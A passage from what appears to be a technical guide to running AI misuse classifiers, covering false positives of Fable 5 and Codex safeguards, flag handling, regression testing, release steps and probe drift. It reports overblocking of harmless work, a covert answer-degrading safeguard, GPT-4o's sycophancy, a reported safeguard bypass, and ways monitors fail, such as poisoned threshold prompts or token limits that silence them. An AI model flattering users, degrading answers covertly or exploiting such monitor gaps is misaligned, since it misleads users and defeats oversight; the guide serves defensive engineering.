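Complaints began immediately, and The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports about blocks triggered by ordinary messages, a security architect's résumé, and software for managing non-research laboratories. These reports show what kinds of errors occur but not how often.

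A different safeguard caused the loudest protest. It targeted requests about developing frontier language models and made Claude's answers worse without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* (mkotlikov) points out that nobody can tell from the 0.03% figure how many of those interventions would hit innocent users, and that outsiders had no way to check it.

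Hiding an intervention also makes false positives harder for the developer to find, because users can't report the ones they don't notice. Within days Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible, saying "we made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026).

On June 12, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because US export controls required it to exclude foreign nationals and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit one. The controls were therefore a response to a missed detection, not to false positives. Anthropic said the bypass had reached only the safety margin, since several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write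 the same exploit code.

Anthropic retrained the cyber classifier anyway. The new version blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't published by how much. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) reports that an update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules on what to flag, with detailed exemptions for harmless uses. After consulting experts, it produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now get through far more often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to Claude Opus 5, so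 Anthropic doesn't yet consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show how much the classifier itself improved, because raising the threshold alone could have produced the same drop while missing more harmful requests. Ruling that out requires the detection rates before and after the change, and Anthropic gives neither. It says only that it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Most of the requests that no longer trigger a fallback were probably harmless, because the original classifier had blocked nearly everything in the field.

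Cybersecurity users have seen less improvement, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still tells them to expect high fallback rates. As of September 2026, Anthropic's false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development.

### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex users

OpenAI had faced a similar problem in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that route high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure, so its error rate can't be compared with Anthropic's.

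The main difference from Fable 5 was that OpenAI applied its checks to accounts. After a false alarm, a developer could therefore lose access to the better model even for unrelated work. To regain access, they had to join the Trusted Access for Cyber program and verify their identity. OpenAI acknowledged that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

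At first, only an alpha version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice when a request was rerouted, although API logs showed which model had answered. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user reports that the model became slower and felt different, and that they then found GPT-5.2 in a log from February 12. The log doesn't show whether a cyber flag caused the switch, so without a notice the user couldn't tell.

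OpenAI now has separate rules for API customers of its newer cyber models. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. A customer that doesn't send an identifier for each end user can lose access for its entire organization. If it does send identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Customers can appeal to regain access before the seven-day restriction ends.

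OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds. If they were simple counts, large customers would eventually exceed them by chance. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a company that sends a million exchanges a day would get 500 flags daily.

### What to do after a flag

These cases cover most of the available responses:

| Response | Harmless user | Attacker | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Gets no answer | Gets no answer | Lost business |
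| Fall back | Gets a weaker model's answer | Gets whatever the weaker model will give | Running a second model |
| Review by a person | Waits, or notices nothing if review comes later | May already have the answer | Reviewers' pay and stored conversations |
| Verified access | Proves who they are, then works normally | Needs a verified account | Vetting and monitoring |

A refusal is the simplest response and suits subjects where even a weaker model's help would be dangerous. Anthropic also uses it when switching to a weaker model would not solve the problem. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company blocks attempts to extract Opus 5's internal reasoning and does not fall back to another model.

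Falling back to a weaker model makes each false alarm much less disruptive, but the switch can last beyond the flagged exchange. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If each exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged and nobody switches back, the weaker model answers on average about 2.5% of the exchanges in a 100-exchange session, 50 times the flag rate. A team that uses fallbacks should therefore measure the share of answers from the weaker model as well as the share of exchanges flagged.

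The fallback also requires work from customers. Bricken and colleagues explain that, by default, the API returns a refusal with the status code for a successful request, so software that checks only for error codes won't notice it. Customers have to enable the fallback on every call, including retries and calls by subagents. If the classifier fires partway through an answer, Opus can continue from the text Fable has already written.

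Switching models would normally mean paying 1.25 to 2 times the basic input price to cache the conversation again. Anthropic charges a tenth of the basic price instead, which cuts that part of the bill by at least 92%. At launch, it charged nothing for input if a classifier blocked the request before any output. To discourage coordinated attacks, it now charges for such blocks in the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates, so harmless users flagged by mistake in those categories also pay.

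People can't review every flag on a large service. At two minutes each, the 500,000 daily flags in the example would take 16,700 hours, the work of more than 2,000 people on eight-hour days. Reviewers need a way to pick out suspicious accounts, and the obvious one is to look for repeated flags. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and the classifier flags 95% of an attacker's exchanges but 0.05% of anyone else's. After one flag, the chance that the user is an attacker is 0.19%. A second, independent flag would raise it to 78%.

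A toxicologist may trigger the classifier every day for the same innocent reason, so repeated flags aren't independent, and a count of flags alone would put many specialists at the top of the reviewers' list. Review also requires logs. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that all traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days, partly to find false positives. As a result, some business customers lost the option of having nothing stored when they use those models.

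Verified access works by changing the base rate of attacks. If attackers are much rarer among verified security researchers than among all users, the developer can raise the threshold for verified researchers and still let fewer attacks through. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers a later version of the model, directs affected teams to verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences. Verification helps established organizations most, and students or independent researchers may find it harder to qualify. A stolen verified account would also be especially valuable to an attacker.

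### Who bears the errors, and how wide the margin should be

A low average flag rate can hide a high false positive rate among a small group of users. If biologists send 0.1% of a service's traffic and the classifier wrongly flags half of their requests, this adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. Anthropic found in 2025 that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. A developer should therefore set separate false positive limits for the professions its classifiers are most likely to wrongly flag.

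Users can also trigger a flag without writing anything suspicious, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A security team's agent might lose access to the better model because it opened a malware report during routine work.

The best argument for a wide margin is that missing a case of misuse can do far more harm than a false alarm. Anthropic contends that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, while a user who triggers a false alarm still gets an answer from a very capable model. It also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. With a wide margin, everyone outside the blocked subjects gets the new model sooner, and biologists are no worse off than if Anthropic had held it back.

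However, each further loosening of the threshold flags more exchanges for every additional harmful one it catches. In the example, suppose that raising the flag rate from 0.05% to 1% increases detection from 95% to 99%. The service then catches 40 more harmful exchanges a day and flags 9.5 million more exchanges in total, or about 237,500 for each additional catch. That might be worthwhile if a single exchange could contribute to a biological weapon and a false alarm only makes the answer slightly worse. It is much harder to justify if a false alarm leads to a refusal, or if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

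Anthropic defended Fable 5 after the Amazon report by arguing that the bypass was minor because weaker models could do the same work. If so, blocking that work prevents little harm directly, and the margin is useful only if it makes more serious jailbreaks harder to find. Anthropic reports that a bug bounty with more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch produced no universal jailbreak, but it hasn't published a comparison with a narrower margin, so outsiders can't tell how much the wider margin, with its extra false positives, contributed to that result.

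A wide margin is easiest to defend when it is temporary and has a visible fallback. Fable 5's margin partly meets those conditions. Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier substantially in about two months, but its only announced change to the cyber classifier in that time made it flag more harmless work. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch, so a staff shortage probably wasn't the only obstacle to narrowing that classifier. Defensive and offensive security work often begin with the same request, and no threshold can separate them in those cases.

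## Testing for regressions, releasing and maintaining the method

By this stage the team has a method that works on one model, in one version of an inference engine, with a threshold that suits recent traffic, and all three will change. At every change, the team repeats its regression tests, which check that what used to work still works. Programmers can test ordinary software by running the old and new code on the same input and comparing the outputs. But a language model's output can differ even when nothing has changed, so the team needs another way to decide whether a new version is worse.

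### Why identical requests get different answers

Setting a model's "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most likely token, instead of picking partly at random, but the same prompt often still gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, reports that a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City."

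The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which is 1,238 and rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines found that the same prompt can get different answers because the batch size varies with how many other people are using the service. When a batch has many requests, each GPU core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself, but when it has few, the software splits each row among several cores so that none sit idle, then combines their partial sums. This changes the order of addition, which can change the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks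 and everything after it. A common explanation had been that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines ruled this out because a model that processes exactly the same batch twice gives exactly the same results.

Thinking Machines wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, which made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model took 42 seconds instead of 26. It had taken 55 seconds before an improvement to the attention routine, and Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimize the rest. Few developers would accept that slowdown for all their users, but it is acceptable for a test suite. The answers can still change with the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs affect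 answers, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

Removing the variation between runs doesn't make a test score exact. If a harmless change to the weights happens to flip three borderline answers from right to wrong, a deterministic engine will reproduce those errors on every run, and the drop in score will look more meaningful than it is.

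### Setting a pass mark

A team can measure how much scores vary by running the current model several times. Suppose it has 1,000 dangerous prompts, and in five runs the current model refuses 96.1%, 96.5%, 95.8%, 96.4% and 96.2% of them. The mean is 96.2 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.27. If the team runs the current model n times and the new one m times, the margin for noise in the difference is

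t · s · √(1/n + 1/m)

where t is 2.13 for a one-sided 95% bound with s estimated from five runs. The team decides that it will accept a loss of at most one percentage point. To be reasonably sure that the true loss is smaller than that, the new model has to score at least 96.2 − 1 plus the margin:

| | One run of the new model | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for noise | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Pass mark | 95.84% | 95.57% |

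A new model that scores 95.8%, a loss of 0.4 points, fails after one run because its true loss could be slightly over the one-point limit. If it averages 95.8% over five runs, it passes. The loss is then probably real but within the limit.

The extra runs also prevent false alarms. If s really is 0.27, a model that is no worse than the old one would fail the one-run test more than 10% of the time, and with 40 tests it would almost certainly fail at least one. With five runs each, it would hardly ever fail. The margin covers only variation between runs on these prompts. It doesn't account for how well the prompts represent real attacks, or how many examples are needed for rare events such as flags.

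An average can also hide a serious change. The team should list the prompts that the old model refused in all five runs and the new model answered in all five, because even two or three of these may reveal a new weakness.

### Changes that spread to other behavior

A developer can't change one behavior of a model in isolation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The rewards applied only with the personality switched on, but the use of these metaphors grew at nearly the same relative rate with it off.

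ChatGPT began overusing the word "goblin" without an obvious drop in any test score. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, a safety researcher suggested checking for "goblin," and in November 2025 OpenAI found that use of the word had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase didn't look alarming. OpenAI connected it to the Nerdy personality only several months later, with GPT-5.4, when Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin." By the time OpenAI found the faulty reward, GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and built new tools for auditing behavior. The effects of a reward for refusing dangerous requests could spread in the same way, for example by making a model evasive about subjects the reward was never meant to cover.

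### The release procedure

Because no single test is reliable, developers release a change in steps:

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed test suite | Known failures, including past incidents | Behavior for which nobody wrote a test |
| 2. Comparison with the previous model | Unintended changes, if people read both models' answers | Faults that both models share; slow change over several releases |
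| 3. Shadow deployment | False alarms, delays and crashes on real traffic | Reactions of users and attackers |
| 4. Small share of users | Problems that arise over whole conversations | Rare faults; changes that users like but shouldn't |
| 5. Full release | Faults that depend on full load or particular hardware | Anything that nobody is watching for |
| 6. Monitoring | Gradual change in traffic, scores or complaints | Successful attacks, which nobody reports |
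| 7. Rollback | Nothing new, but it limits the damage | Harm that has already happened |

For the second step, it helps to compare the new model with one from a year ago as well as with its immediate predecessor, because a behavior that grows a little with each release can go unnoticed in every comparison between consecutive releases.

Shadow deployment suits classifiers and probes but is much less useful for a method that changes the model. The team has to pay to generate a second answer to every request, and it can compare only single replies, because each conversation continues from what the old model wrote.

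In the fourth step, the team should assign the new version by user instead of by request, and keep each group of users on it for a few days before adding more, because some problems appear only in long or resumed sessions.

A probe and its threshold are specific to a particular model, so to prepare for a rollback, the team should store the model, probe, threshold and engine version as one bundle and restore them together. The rollback tools can also fail. In one outage described on OpenAI's status page, a rollback restored service, but then an undetected bug in the deployment system interfered with the configuration, and customers saw errors again.

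### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI followed most of these steps but still released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

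Before launching the new model, OpenAI tested it offline on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and ran safety tests that mostly covered malicious users. Experts also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. The offline results were generally good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts thought it felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI launched the model based on the positive offline and A/B test results.

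The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem quickly, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so a very large number could have used the faulty model.

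OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and planned an optional early-testing phase for some models. It also committed to letting behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. That commitment matters most here, because a larger A/B test would only have confirmed that people liked being flattered. Someone needed the authority to stop the launch on the experts' judgment.

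### Faults in the serving system

A model can also get worse when nobody has touched its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three bugs that overlapped in August and September of that year:

- From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on September 18.
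- From August 25, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. Anthropic reversed it on September 2.
- In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed an old workaround that it thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most likely token. Anthropic undid the change for different models between September 4 and 12, and later switched to a slightly slower but exact method.

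Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried its changes on small groups first. But its tests were too noisy to detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first bug misrouted 0.8% of requests. Even if misrouting lowered the test score on those requests by 20 points, the average would fall by only 0.16 points, well within the margin for noise in the example above. But the errors were concentrated on some users, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

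Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, continuous tests on the production system, a check for unexpected characters, and better tools for investigating complaints.

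Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second set of problems, in 2026, involving three changes, two of which had unintended effects. On March 26, Anthropic started clearing Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour away. A bug caused the system to clear it again at every later turn, so Claude no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce internally. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

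On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing without a drop in any score. It later removed the prompt's lines one at a time while running a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one test, and withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt. It also promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable, and said that more of its staff would use the public version of the product.

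None of these incidents directly involved a safety method, but classifiers run on the same kind of infrastructure and could have the same faults. Users reported most of these problems before tests caught them. Users also complain when a classifier blocks harmless work, but an attacker who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to report it, so a fault that lets attacks through would probably take longer to detect. A team therefore needs to send known attacks through the live system regularly and check that it still stops them.

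### Probes after a model update

If the next model has layers of a different width, the old probe can't run on it, and the team has to train a new one. After a smaller update, the probe still runs, but it may no longer be accurate.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and seed, the type of update made a large difference. (Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to serve.)

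| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model with LoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Probes for personal data failed most often, with a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for telling dangerous requests from harmless lookalikes. Retraining a probe on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the activations but in a slightly different form. Realignment, which takes fewer resources than retraining, runs the same unlabeled prompts through the old and updated models and learns a map between their activations. Duan tried it on 111 damaged probes and it fixed all of them, where "fixed" meant recovering at least half of the lost AUC.

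AUC can look fine while the deployed probe is failing. It depends only on how the scores rank, so it doesn't change if an update raises every score by the same amount. But the threshold stays where it was, so more harmless prompts exceed it. If harmless scores are normally distributed and the threshold flags 1% of them, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases that to about 15%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept each probe and its 1% threshold fixed across 16 public model updates, including ordinary version upgrades. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, the worst case would mean about 1.5 million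 wrong flags a day instead of 100,000.

The repair is simple if the team has kept the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold. The team scores them with the new model and moves the threshold until 1% score above it. In the first nine tests, this brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Realignment alone didn't restore the rate, which was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine tests with one way of fitting the map.

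The stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 of them and a 1% target, only ten can be above the threshold. If someone inserts ten attacks with very high scores, the threshold rises to just below those scores. Shire and Kim found that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests when 1% of the prompts were poisoned this way.

Resetting the threshold also doesn't measure how many attacks the probe now catches. After every update, the team should test the probe on labeled attacks from each category of harm, and realign or retrain it if detection has dropped in any category.

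### Quantization and drifting traffic

Duan's quantization results are reassuring about probes, but the model's own refusals may be less stable. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which quantization usually made models less safe, but sometimes made them refuse more, and moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. Some methods also fine-tune the model while quantizing it, so *Q-resafe* (2025) tests models quantized with ordinary data, with harmful data, and with just ten examples that emphasize obedience. Standard quality benchmarks can't replace such tests, as the title of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) indicates. A team should run its safety suite on the quantized model that users will get, and treat each change in number format as a new release.

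Even if the model stays the same, a new product, a new language or a school term can change the traffic, shifting the scores of harmless requests and with them the false-positive rate. The detector that Leong tested checks for such shifts without labels by measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of recent scores and a stored reference set. If 5% of reference scores are above 0.5 but 30% of recent ones are, the gap is at least 0.25. With 100 scores in each set, the gap due to chance alone is at most about 0.19 in 95% of comparisons.

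The detector caught 86.8% of artificial shifts without a false alarm on a matching stream that hadn't shifted. With windows of 100 scores, it took about 40 requests on average to detect a shift. These were easy cases, because most of the shifted streams consisted mainly of harmful prompts. In production, harmful requests could become ten times as common and still be too rare to change the score distribution noticeably. This kind of monitoring can show a team that its threshold no longer suits ordinary users, but it is unlikely to reveal a new jailbreak.

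Leong also describes a fault that checking traffic would not explain. Some monitors are reasoning models, which use up tokens before giving a verdict. When he limited three of them to 16 tokens, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts, and code that reads an empty reply as a default score would continue as normal. OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on harmless prompts and 117 on attacks. An engineer who cuts the limit to save time could therefore stop the monitor from working on attacks before it stops working on harmless prompts. Counting empty replies as failures, and alerting someone when they increase, would expose the fault immediately.

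### Ownership and retirement

Researchers usually move on to the next method after developing one, but testing and maintenance continue for as long as the method is in use. After users complained about Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to investigate full time. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that they found no single large cause but several small ones, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches for turning pieces of code on and off, and planned to remove another 80. OpenAI then made a staffed team permanently responsible for how Codex performs in real use.

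A safety method needs the same arrangement on a smaller scale. The owner should be the team that runs the classifiers or trains the models, because it hears about new releases first. That team needs the training data, the labeled attacks, the stored harmless prompts, the retraining code, and a record of why the threshold was chosen. The best test of a handover is to have someone other than the authors retrain the method and reproduce its results while the authors are still available to answer questions.

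The owner also decides when to retire the method, and has good reason to do so if the newest model resists the same attacks without it or if another safeguard catches everything it catches. The team can check the first by running its attacks with the method switched off, and the second by leaving the method in shadow deployment for a few weeks and counting the harmful requests that only it flags. If nobody has time to retrain the method for new models, the team should replace it or switch it off openly, because other teams may be relaxing their own safeguards on the assumption that it works.

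Removing an old safeguard is also risky, as Anthropic found when it deleted the workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug, so removal should go through the same release steps as any other change. Methods that act during training are harder to remove completely. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality before GPT-5.5 launched, but text from earlier models was already in the new model's fine-tuning data, and GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had.
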